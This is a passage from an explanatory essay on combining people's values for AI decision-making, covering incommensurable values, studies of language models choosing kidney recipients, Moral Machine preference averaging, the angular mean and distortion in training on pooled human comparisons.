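Surveys can also ask people directly how an outsider should settle a conflict of interests. In three further versions of the hotel experiment, a robot chose the drink. Maximin best described 63% of participants when they were told nothing about the guests' relationship, 83% when the guests were friends and 71% when they were strangers. With about 35 people in each group, these differences may be due to chance.

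In another part of the study, participants chose two or three drinks in a row for the same guests. They often let one guest do worse on one drink and made up for it with another drink. Over the whole series, maximin best described 87% of those who chose two drinks and 71% of those who chose three. An assistant that treated each decision separately would miss this because it wouldn't track who had lost out earlier.

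Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared a different pair of rules. The utilitarian rule adds the groups' gains, while the other multiplies them, as in the city's earlier calculation with a fallback. Moore and colleagues call the second rule *contractualist* because it comes from the theory of bargains that all parties could accept. Participants, all adults in the United States, saw how three proposals would affect three equally large groups, for example by reducing the cost of a medical visit.

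| | Group 1 saves | Group 2 saves | Group 3 saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Addition selects the second proposal and multiplication the third. When the rules disagreed like this, participants who saw only the numbers chose the product's answer 54% of the time and the sum's answer 17%. With charts, they chose the product's answer 67% to 76% of the time and the sum's 11% to 18%. Random guessing would have led to each answer being chosen a third of the time.

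This is strong evidence against simple addition but weaker evidence for multiplication. Moore and colleagues found that participants also preferred the proposals selected by multiplication to those selected by maximin or by a sum with a penalty for inequality. At two settings of the penalty, however, the penalised sum and multiplication always selected the same proposal, so the experiment could not show which rule fit participants' views better. Changing the starting point can also change which proposal multiplication selects, as it did with the city's fallback. If every group saved another $100 under every proposal, multiplication would select the second proposal too, with a product of 4.08 million against 3.44 million. Participants may simply have refused to leave one group with almost nothing.

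Moore and colleagues also gave the task to a 2023 version of GPT-4. It chose the product rule's answer even more often than people did, but in some versions of the task it did no better than chance when both rules gave the same answer. That result is weak evidence about current systems because the model is old.

If the city adopts multiplication because most participants preferred it, a majority decides how to combine views, and Farah could object to that too. But the choice of rule may not affect many decisions. Moore and colleagues estimate that addition and multiplication lead to different decisions in 17% of randomly generated cases. They found differences far less often in existing data, in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday dilemmas and 89 of 12,600 from the Moral Machine, a survey about accidents involving self-driving cars. The city could run several rules on each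 decision and ask residents to debate only the cases where the results differ.

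## What if some values cannot be weighed against each other?

Every rule so far assumes that residents have trade-offs to report. A resident might object that safety and fairness are too different for any exchange rate between them to be correct. That resident would still have to write a number on the city's form, but it would not describe what they think.

### No common unit, no ranking, and parity

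People who say that two values cannot be weighed may mean only that the values have no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the word *incommensurable* to Greek mathematics. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, yet the diagonal is longer. Values can also be clearly ranked without a common unit. Somebody who thinks that no amount of convenience could make up for a death has no exchange rate between the two but can easily choose between them. The philosopher James Griffin called this *trumping*. It may explain why some of the British participants rejected every policy that carried a risk of death.

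*Incomparability* is a stronger claim. If two options are incomparable, neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison between them holds. Incomparable options can't be measured in a common unit, because a shared scale would put them in order.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that there is also *parity*. Options on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was less creative than the other, but they worked in such different fields that it would be a mistake to call them equally creative. We can still compare them, since we can compare Mozart with a mediocre sculptor, who is clearly less creative.

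The city can choose a programme without a common unit, because it only needs a ranking. Incomparability and parity are more serious problems, because a single weighting would rank options that have no correct ranking.

### Two careers and a small improvement

The standard example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good, but the *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that they are not:

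1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the better-paid legal career would beat the musical one. Since it does not, the original careers are not equally good.

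The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the first three steps. The second is hard to deny. The first and third are based on what seems true to the person choosing, and philosophers disagree about what explains that impression.

| Explanation | What is true of the two careers | What the chooser may do, according to Chang |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but the chooser can't tell which | Flip a coin |
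| Vagueness | "Better" is too imprecise to give an answer | Make the word more precise, in any permissible way |
| Incomparability | No comparison holds | Pick either one at random |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Not flip a coin |

The last column follows Chang's 2024 book chapter *Human in the Loop!*. It shows what is permissible because of how the options compare. Someone could still have a separate reason to flip a coin, such as saving time.

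Ignorance is the simplest explanation for why choices are hard, and it surely accounts for many cases. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that it accounts for all of them. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The choice would have remained hard even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that the student might still not have known how much each of these things mattered. Wang regards the ignorance view as a minority position among philosophers.

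John Broome, who favours vagueness as the explanation, compares one musical career with a row of legal careers ranging from dreadful to superb. The musical career is better than the dreadful legal careers and worse than the superb ones, and neither seems better in a zone between them. If incomparability or parity were the explanation, it would be false throughout that zone that the legal career is better, and also false that the musical one is. But the zone seems to have blurred edges. Near the top edge, it is false that the musical career is better, and unclear whether the legal one is. Broome's *collapsing principle* says that if it is false that one option is better, and not false that the other is, then the other is better. The legal career near the edge would therefore be better, which contradicts its being unclear. Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague. He adds that a vague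 zone may be wide, and that the choices in it may matter a great deal.

Several philosophers have published counterexamples to the collapsing principle, so Broome's proof is not very secure. But a simpler argument supports his conclusion. We already need vagueness to explain words like "bald" and "heap", and if it also explains hard choices, we don't need an additional relation between values.

Chang's argument for parity also uses a series of cases. It starts with a sculptor who is clearly worse than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Each later sculptor is slightly better than the one before, ending with Michelangelo. Chang thinks such a small improvement can't make two such different artists incomparable if the previous sculptor was comparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. But the same kind of reasoning leads to the false conclusion that one grain of sand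 is a heap, because removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

Neither argument settles the matter. Wang calls a choice *hard* whenever neither option is better and the two are not equal, which leaves open whether parity is the reason. He also rejects Chang's ban on coin flips in minor cases, such as choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. For the city, the ban would matter most in serious cases. A coin flip gives two patients with equal claims to a kidney a fair chance each. But no one is owed an equal chance when the city chooses between safety and fairness, and residents could reasonably expect a reason instead.

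### A range of weights

A small change to the city's weighted totals reproduces the pattern in Raz's example. Suppose option L scores 8 on safety and 2 on fairness, and option C scores 2 on safety and 8 on fairness. The city accepts any weight on safety from 0.4 to 0.6, instead of a single weight, and puts the remainder on fairness. It counts one option as better only if that option has the higher total at every weight in the range.

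| Weight on safety | Option L | Option L, improved to 8.2 and 2.2 | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

L scores 1.2 higher than C at one end of the range and 1.2 lower at the other, so neither option is better. The improved L scores 0.2 higher than the original at every weight, but still scores lower than C at a weight of 0.4. L and C therefore pass the small-improvement test. They would fail it if the city used only the middle weight, 0.5, because they tie there and any improvement to L would make it better than C. With the range, L's scores on both considerations would have to rise by more than 1.2 points before L was better than C.

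A range can also represent gaps in the preferences of a whole society. Harsanyi's original theorem assumed that everybody can rank every pair of gambles. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allow both individuals and society to leave some pairs unranked. They represent each person by a set of utility functions, and a person prefers one gamble to another only if all of that person's functions favour it. If society must be indifferent whenever everyone is, its preferences come from a set of aggregation rules, each of them utilitarian in a generalised sense. Requiring society also to prefer whatever everyone prefers limits those rules further.

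Gaps in society's ranking can therefore arise in two ways. Suppose that if the city chooses L over C, Ben loses 0.5 units, while Ana has two utility functions, one showing a gain of 2 and the other a loss of 1. Even if the city counts their units equally, the total change is either +1.5 or −1.5, so the city cannot rank L against C. Now suppose each resident has only one utility function, with a gain of 2 for Ana and a loss of 1.5 for Ben, but the city accepts any weight for one of Ana's units between half and all of one of Ben's. The total then lies between −0.5 and +0.5, so the city again cannot rank the two options, even though each resident can.

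The range of weights can be interpreted in three ways, all of which give the same table. Each weight could be one way of making "better overall" precise (Broome's view), a candidate for a true weight that nobody knows, or one of several attitudes that a reasonable person may take. Wang prefers the last reading and borrows it from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members have different but permissible rankings.

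A range therefore represents what vagueness and parity have in common without distinguishing between them. It does partly explain Chang's idea that options on a par are in the same neighbourhood of value. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, a large enough improvement in safety alone can make L better than C. If the city accepted every weight from 0 to 1, L could never be better than C while C was fairer, however safe L became, which is closer to incomparability. On any reading, though, the ends of the range are too sharp. A city that can't say whether safety deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.55 is unlikely to know that 0.6 is acceptable and 0.601 is not.

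### Undecided people and divided populations

A city may have no ranking of L and C even though every resident has one. Suppose half the residents put a weight of exactly 0.6 on safety and the other half exactly 0.4. The first half prefer L by 1.2 points and the second half prefer C by the same margin, so nobody faces a hard choice. If all the residents instead accept every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, they agree completely, but none of them can rank the two options. Disagreement between people and incommensurable values within a person can therefore each occur without the other.

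An ordinary survey could easily fail to show the difference. If the undecided residents have to choose and do so at random, about half will pick L, just as in the divided city. An analyst who fits a weight to the answers will get roughly 0.5 in either case. Asking the same people again would help, because the divided residents would repeat their answers and many of the undecided ones would switch. But inattention also makes people switch, so the instability in the earlier kidney surveys could come partly from hard choices and partly from noise.

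The two cities need different remedies. In the divided city, any decision overrules half of the residents, so the city needs a procedure that the losers can accept. A weight of 0.5 might be a fair compromise. In the undecided city, neither option would overrule anyone, and a weight of 0.5 would do harm. It would impose a precise trade-off that no resident holds, and it would rank the improved L above C even though every resident denies that it is better.

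Surveys can let people express indecision, but someone then has to interpret it. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, describing each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of dependants. In their pilot, 60 people had to choose one of the patients in each of 15 questions, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

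| How the coin flips count | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| No coin offered | 83% |
| Ignore the flips | 89% |
| Count each flip as half a vote for each patient | 77% |

If people chose the coin only when they thought the patients equally deserving, splitting those votes evenly should have matched the result from the group that had no coin option. McElfresh and colleagues reject that hypothesis, and also the hypothesis that ignoring the flips makes no difference. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the figures imply that about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. Many people who chose the coin apparently leaned towards one patient.

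People who wanted a coin flip may have had other reasons for it. The researchers mention people who find both patients deserving, people who see strong points on each side, and people who do not want to play God. Wanting a coin flip is also a poor test for parity because, if Chang is right, someone who recognises that two patients are on a par should not want to decide between them that way.

### Systems with a single score

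An AI system that gives each option a single total can only rank one option above another or treat them as equal, so it cannot represent a hard choice. Chang and Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, both see this as a basic fault in current designs. Goodman argues that parity, where options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal, exposes the limits of describing choice by a utility function, and that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve.

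In a 2025 article, which he summarises in *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, the legal scholar Allan McCay argues that incommensurability could slow the automation of legal work, which often requires people to weigh justice against efficiency, or rights against risk. He says an AI system that was excellent at other tasks but could not handle such conflicts would be only "super-ish". McCay suggests that developers build systems that can recognise these conflicts, and test how well the systems deal with them.

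Wang gives the most precise version of the objection. Some systems avoid a single score by listing the *Pareto front*, the options that no other option beats on every consideration. But this doesn't identify hard choices either. Suppose the city adds option N, which scores 3 on safety and 5 on fairness. N is fairer than L and safer than C, so it stays on the list. Yet both L and C have higher totals than N at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so rejecting N is easy. A system's uncertainty doesn't identify hard choices either, because a 50% chance for each of two options could reflect a hard choice, a tie or missing information.

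His remedy, another form of the range of weights, is to give the system several scoring rules with slightly different weights and have it report a preference only when they all agree. A short program could produce the table for L and C and mark the choice as hard, so Goodman's limit applies to single scores rather than to computers in general. The developers would still have to decide which weights to include, and too narrow a range would leave some hard choices unmarked.

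Language models are different because nobody has given them an explicit list of weights. They readily describe a dilemma as hard when asked. Wang does not count this as recognising a hard choice, because he thinks a language model is playing the part of a decision-maker rather than weighing objectives of its own. That argument looks weaker when the model itself books the treatment or moves the money, because its choices then have the same effects as anyone else's, whatever is happening inside it.

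### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when they are allowed to decline to decide. The researchers used the patients and questions from earlier kidney studies, including the one with the coin, and compared people's answers with those of models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times.

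When people had to pick a patient, they chose the less popular one in 17% of answers. The eight models in that comparison did so in 0.2% to 6%. The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across nearly all the questions, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose those either.

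Some models seemed to let one consideration override the others. In a separate experiment with eight types of patient, the two DeepSeek models nearly always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health and drinking habits. People also favoured younger patients but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Few choices will be hard for a system with a strict order of priority, because the first consideration almost always settles them.

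This is good evidence that these models answered more decisively than people in the same situation, but weaker evidence about the models' values. Asking one model repeatedly is like asking one person many times, so the answers should vary less than a crowd's. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair when many users consult a single system, since its answers then replace the crowd's. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

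Making a model more random did not help. At the highest randomness setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time, but much of their output was gibberish. Training on human answers worked better. The researchers trained four open models, which had never chosen the coin before, on 30 decisions from each of 132 people. Afterwards the models chose it often, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a coin.

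Part of that mismatch may come from how people answered, though their answers were not completely random. If everyone had flipped coins in a random 30% of cases, the rate in the pilot, a model that did the same would have put 70% of its flips on cases where the person did not flip. But small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, could predict 76% of that person's other answers, including coin flips. A network trained on everyone's answers predicted only 67%, about the same as the best language model. People seem to differ in which cases they find hard, so a system trained on the whole population has no single pattern of indecision to copy.

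### Returning the choice to people

Chang does not share Goodman's view that hard choices limit AI. She wants a system to recognise them and then "halt its processing and await human input" (quoted in Wang). Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her one-year project to build such systems with simplified models. In one application, a hiring system would rank most candidates itself but flag those who were on a par. The hiring committee would then decide which values mattered most in that case, and its decision would change how the system ranked later candidates.

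We can picture this as narrowing the range of weights. If the city committed itself to fairness and accepted only weights from 0.4 to 0.48 on safety, C would beat both versions of L. Chang would involve people because a commitment can create a new reason for choosing an option, rather than uncover an existing one. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, agrees that AI can help people form such commitments. But he argues that if the values of the options don't determine a rational choice without AI, its help will not change that.

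The proposal suits a person choosing a career much better than it suits a city. Only the clarinettist has to live with a commitment to music, but an official who commits the city to fairness also commits residents who would have chosen safety. When residents disagree, asking "people" to decide requires specifying which people, so the city must still choose an aggregation rule.

Wang adds that people can't always step in. A self-driving car could face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous. In such cases the system could pick at random, or it could revise its own objectives until it had a preference, as people sometimes do. Wang knows of no system that can do this as independently as people can. He also warns that a machine that could might change its objectives in ways nobody wanted.

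People can instead make the hard choice once, when they set the rules. Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues simulated liver transplants in the United States under hundreds of rules for sharing organs between regions. Wider sharing gives sicker patients a better chance but means the organs travel farther. The researchers discarded any rule that was worse than another on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers have chosen, a computer can rank patients for every new organ without further input from them.

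### Paralysis and exploitation

Critics reply that a decision-maker can't avoid trade-offs. If the city picks L, it has acted as though safety deserved a weight of at least 0.5, whatever it says about incommensurable values. A reader of McCay's post argues that nearly every action has some chance of trading one such value for another, so anyone who refused to make these trades would be constantly paralyzed.

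The first part of this is true but proves little. Choosing L is consistent with every weight from 0.5 to 0.6, so it does not reveal an exact trade-off, and the city may not have had one before it chose. The second part assumes that the city may choose an option only if it is better than all the others. A weaker rule lets the city choose any option that no other option beats at every admissible weight. With a finite number of options, at least one always qualifies. Here the rule excludes N and allows L or C, so a range of weights can guide action without giving a complete ranking.

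The same reader also argues that if you think two values are probably incommensurable but might not be, you should act as if they were commensurable. You have a reason to prefer one option if they are commensurable, and no reason to prefer either if they aren't. The argument assumes that incommensurable values give no guidance at all, but they still rule out N. Even if the city accepts the argument, it has to choose a weight. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely to be the true one, the average is 0.5, and L and C tie.

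Exploitation is a more serious danger. Suppose the city has adopted the improved version of L, and a contractor offers to replace it with C. Neither is better, so the city may accept. The contractor then offers to replace C with the original L, and the city may accept for the same reason. The city now has the original L instead of the improved one, and it may have paid a fee for each exchange. The original is worse on both safety and fairness, so two permissible exchanges have left the city worse off by its own standards at every weight in the range.

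The city could prevent this by fixing a single weight, even an arbitrary one. It would then have a complete ranking and could not be led step by step to a worse option, but it would also rank the improved L above or below C without a reason. Alternatively, it could keep the range and remember what it has given up, much as the hotel owners' planner needed to count the years. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already exchanged would then block the second deal.

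The drawback is that two cities with the same values and options may have to choose differently because of their histories. An AI system would also need a reliable record of earlier decisions. If one copy advised the department that gave up the improved L, and another copy without access to that record advised the department that took the original in return, the city would lose just as it did to the contractor.

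## What happens when AI systems act on averaged preferences?

The best-known attempt to run an AI system on averaged preferences is *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017). It used the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars and assumed that everyone has an exact weighting, even for choices between lives. In a typical dilemma, a car with failed brakes can hit a wall and kill three passengers, including a young girl, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog, who are crossing on a red light.

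Their system works in four steps:

1. *Collect choices.* The survey's website supplied 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. *Learn each person's weighting.* The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs would die and whether the victims were crossing legally. They assumed that people score an outcome by a weighted sum of these numbers plus some random error, and looked for the weights that made each person's choices most likely.
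3. *Average.* They took the mean of all 1.3 million weightings.
4. *Decide.* In a new dilemma, the system treats the averaged weighting, with its random error, as a description of how the population would vote, and applies a voting rule.

The fourth step is easy. Noothigattu and his colleagues proved that the outcome with the highest average score wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. The Borda count is one such rule. A cycle like the one among Ana, Ben and Cara cannot arise, but only because the third step treats real disagreement as random error around a single weighting. The researchers meant the system as a last resort, for when the car cannot avoid a crash and the law does not settle what it should do.

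*Ethical Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Ravikumar, one of the researchers, shows how they tested the system. In simulations with invented voters, whose true weights they knew, the system picked the right one of five outcomes 84.3% of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% of the time with 100. The real respondents had made about 14 each. The researchers could not check the learning step on these 1.3 million people, because nobody knows what they would choose together in a new dilemma. They could check only the averaging step, by comparing its choices with a simulated vote among the learned weightings. That comparison would come out well even if the weightings were wrong.

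Later evidence suggests that many of them were. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted similar weightings to 200 Moral Machine respondents who had made about 69 comparisons each. The weightings correctly predicted only 60% of the same people's other answers, compared with 50% for random guessing. As in the earlier surveys, such errors make it hard to tell how much people really disagree.

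### When the same 40% always lose

Acting on averaged preferences can leave a minority with no influence on decisions, and better data would not solve this. Suppose a hospital's AI system ranks patients for treatment, and 60% of the public want younger patients to go first while 40% want older patients to go first. Both groups feel equally strongly. Youth has a weight of 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, so the average weight is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. The ranking depends only on the sign of that number, so the system puts the younger patient first every time, as it would if the 40% did not exist.

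Feffer, Heidari and Lipton show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) that this is the extreme case of a general pattern. A weighting with several numbers is a direction in space, so the angle between two weightings can measure how much they disagree. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, two people disagree on a share of comparisons equal to the angle between their weightings divided by 180 degrees. The table applies this to a 40% minority when everyone answers honestly.

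| Angle between the groups | Comparisons they disagree on | Disputes the minority wins under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

A minority that mostly agrees with the majority gets nearly its proportional share of the disputes. The more it disagrees, the less it gets.

Dishonest answers make this worse. Suppose a 60% majority cares only about safety and a 40% minority only about fairness, so their weightings are 90 degrees apart, and every reported weighting must have the same length. The majority can pretend to dislike fairness by reporting 0.745 for safety and −0.667 for fairness, while the minority honestly reports 0 for safety and 1 for fairness. The average is then 0.447 for safety and 0 for fairness, so the system ranks options on safety alone, and the minority cannot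 improve its position by changing its report. Feffer and his colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups' reports are stable, meaning that neither group can gain by changing its own. When a 40% minority is more than about 138 degrees from the majority, no stable pair of reports exists, so one side always has a reason to change its answers.

Taking the median of each weight would remove the reward for lying in this setting, but the majority would then win every dispute, even when everyone was honest.

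The objection to the hospital's system is that one averaged weighting may settle thousands of cases, with the same people losing every time. Somebody who cares only about total satisfaction may still see nothing wrong with this. If every decision matters equally to everyone, following the 60% satisfies the most people each time.

### Averaging the angles

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different average. When people's weightings are all scaled to the same length, the ordinary mean points in the direction that minimises the sum of squared straight-line distances to them. The *angular mean* minimises the sum of squared angles instead. In the hospital, a rule that lies *x* degrees from the majority's weighting lies 180 − *x* degrees from the minority's, so the angular mean minimises 0.6*x*² + 0.4(180 − *x*)². This is 12,960 at the majority's weighting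 and is lowest at 72 degrees, where it is 7,776. A rule at that angle agrees with the majority on 60% of comparisons and with the minority on 40%.

This compromise gives most of its weight to a feature that neither group cares about. A rule can lie 72 degrees from "younger first" only if it also uses another feature, so it gives youth a weight of 0.31 and gives 0.95 to, for example, how late a patient's surname comes in the alphabet. Ranking patients by surname alone would match each group's wishes half the time, and the small weight on youth raises the majority's share from 50% to 60%. If the hospital measures both features in standard deviations, a patient whose surname is half a standard deviation later in the alphabet goes ahead of one who is a full standard deviation younger.

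The rule seems unfair to the patients, even though it is fixed and public and gives the minority its way in 40% of cases instead of none. A lottery could give the two groups the same shares without putting everyone named Adams at a permanent disadvantage. A weight of zero is also ambiguous. Residents who give no weight to surnames may have no opinion about them, but residents who give no weight to ethnicity probably mean that it must not count. The formula treats both answers the same way.

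A tiny change in people's preferences can also reverse the rule's result. If both groups slightly preferred late surnames, with a weight of 0.01, the angular mean would put about 0.95 on late surnames. An equally slight dislike would shift that 0.95 to early surnames.

Counting all comparisons equally understates the majority's advantage. When two patients differ greatly in age, the small weight on youth is often enough to decide between them, so the minority wins mostly when the ages are close and it has little at stake. If each comparison counts in proportion to the age difference, the majority's share rises from 60% to about 65%.

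The angular mean works much better when groups care about different things than when they want opposite things. When the majority cares only about safety and the minority only about fairness, it gives safety a weight of 0.81 and fairness 0.59. The minority wins exactly 40% of disputes, compared with 37% under the ordinary mean, and the ranking uses no irrelevant feature.

### What the theorems guarantee

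Baharav and her colleagues proved that if a group makes up a share *s* of the population, the angle between its weighting and the angular mean is at most (1 − *s*) times 180 degrees. If differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the group therefore agrees with the angular mean's rankings on at least a share *s* of comparisons in the long run. This holds for any number of groups and features. The ordinary mean does not guarantee this, as the hospital example shows.

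The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts accidental agreement. A system that ranked options by tossing coins would agree with each person on about half of all comparisons, which is more than the proportional share of any group smaller than half the population. In a population of many small groups, a system that ignored everyone's preferences could therefore meet the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only the long run. When the hospital has two patients to rank, only one group gets its way. Larger batches can have the same problem if the options differ in only one respect, such as age. Baharav and her colleagues proved that no fixed weighting can always give every group its share within each batch, even on average over batches. The shortfall shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size, so it matters much less for a ranking of 1,000 patients than for a choice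 between three programmes.

A different kind of rule, *Proportional Sequential Borda*, can do better. It picks the option with the highest Borda score, reduces each group's weight according to how much the group contributed to that score, then repeats this for the next place in the ranking. The rule gives every group its proportional share of the comparisons in every batch, rounded down to a whole number. But the city loses the simplicity of publishing one set of weights for every case.

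For a city with money for one programme, all that matters is which programme ranks first, and none of these guarantees covers that. Suppose the hospital can treat only one of 100 patients, whose ages and surname positions follow independent bell curves. The patient the angular mean ranks first will be younger than average about four times in five, so the minority gets much less than 40% of what it wants.

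### Three sets of real preferences

Baharav and her colleagues compared these rules using data from the Moral Machine, surveys about kidney patients, and a food charity that had asked 19 people about who should receive donations. The choice of rule hardly mattered. The ordinary and angular means were never more than 1.2 degrees apart, because the weightings were fairly similar. Two voters in the kidney data typically differed by 57 degrees, which means they would disagree on about a third of comparisons.

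The researchers report results as multiples of each voter's proportional share, which can make the results look better than they are. In the kidney data, the least satisfied of 404 voters got about 135 times that share under the angular mean. But one voter's share is a quarter of one percent, so this person agreed with only about a third of the system's comparisons, while a coin flip would have matched their choice about half the time.

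To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features on which voters differed most. The table converts their results into the share of comparisons on which the least satisfied voter agreed with each rule.

| Two-feature data | Proportional share | Ordinary mean | Angular mean | Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients, 404 voters | 0.25% | 0.07% | 0.8% | 19% |
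| Moral Machine, 137 voters | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 22% |
| Food donations, 19 voters | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

The angular mean gives everyone at least their proportional share, as the theorem predicts, while the ordinary mean fails to do so in two of the three cases. But some voters lose about 99% of the time even under the angular mean. A rule that can adjust within a batch helps those voters far more than a better way of averaging does.

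The Moral Machine "voters" are probably whole countries. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) builds 137 voters from the same survey, one for each country with enough answers. If the voters are countries, the similarity of these weightings is weak evidence about whether individuals agree.

### Training on pooled comparisons

Developers of language models also combine preferences, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer pools their comparisons and trains one model on them. Each comparison counts equally, no matter who made it, so an annotator who makes ten times as many comparisons has ten times as much weight.

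Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse this procedure, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that users ask the same mix of questions as in training. Under these assumptions, the trained model's average effect on everyone's welfare is the same as if it answered each question by copying the choice of a randomly picked annotator. If 60% of annotators always prefer younger patients and 40% always prefer older ones, the model favours the younger patient 60% of the time. If a developer then makes the model always give its highest-scoring answer, it favours the younger patient every time.

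Copying a random annotator can lose a lot of welfare because it ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose Ana values a point of safety at 3 and a point of fairness at 1, while Ben values safety at 1 and fairness at 3. A system faces two equally common decisions.

| Choosing the first option over the second | Safety | Fairness | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | +2 | −1 | +5 | −1 |
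| Decision 2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +5 |

Always choosing the first option would make both of them better off over time. But they disagree about each decision, so a system that copies one of them at random chooses each option half the time and achieves none of the possible gain over a coin toss.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines this kind of shortfall. *Distortion* is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare that a method delivers. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the distortion from copying a random person can be arbitrarily large. Training on pooled comparisons has the same effect as copying a random person if annotators are perfectly consistent and all see the same mix of questions, so its distortion has no limit either. The worst cases resemble Ana and Ben's, with a few people caring intensely about something that most people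 mildly oppose.

Real annotators are not perfectly consistent, and they waver more when they care less, so their choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are. This also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers short answers, and would honestly choose them 60% of the time, can pull the model further towards short answers by choosing them every time.

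### Measuring a model by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare such methods by a model's *impact*, which is how much more or less of each feature it delivers on average than a coin toss. In Ana and Ben's case, always choosing the first option in decision 1 delivers 1 more point of safety than a coin toss and 0.5 fewer points of fairness. In decision 2 the two numbers are swapped. The average impact over both decisions is 0.25 points of each feature. This is worth 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 1 to Ana, and it is also worth 1 to Ben.

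A person's welfare is always a weighted sum of the impact, so finding a good model is a standard optimisation problem. The developer looks for the point in the set of possible impacts that maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities, in line with Harsanyi's theorem, and can add limits such as a minimum for each person. A single model can also match the average impact of several others, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, by varying its answers at random.

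This gives a practical way to run a *random dictatorship*, in which the system draws a person at random and does what that person would want. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then they do best by having told the truth. Each group also wins its proportional share of disputes on average. The table compares random dictatorship with the other rules for the hospital. A value of 1 means a group gets its way every time, and −1 means it never does.

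| Rule | Disputes the majority wins | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Angular mean | 60% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 0.06 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Nobody worse off than with a coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random dictatorship is slightly better for the minority than the angular mean, because the minority is as likely to win when the age difference is large as when it is small. It also needs no irrelevant feature. But two patients with identical records may receive different treatment on different days, which many people would find arbitrary in a public service.

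Feffer and colleagues collect older objections to the method. Allan Gibbard, who studied such lotteries in the 1970s, thought they leave too much to chance. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions". That worry is serious if the city draws one resident to set policy for years, but weaker if the system makes a new draw for each of thousands of small decisions, because each group's preferences will then decide a share of cases close to the group's share of residents.

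### Limits on harm

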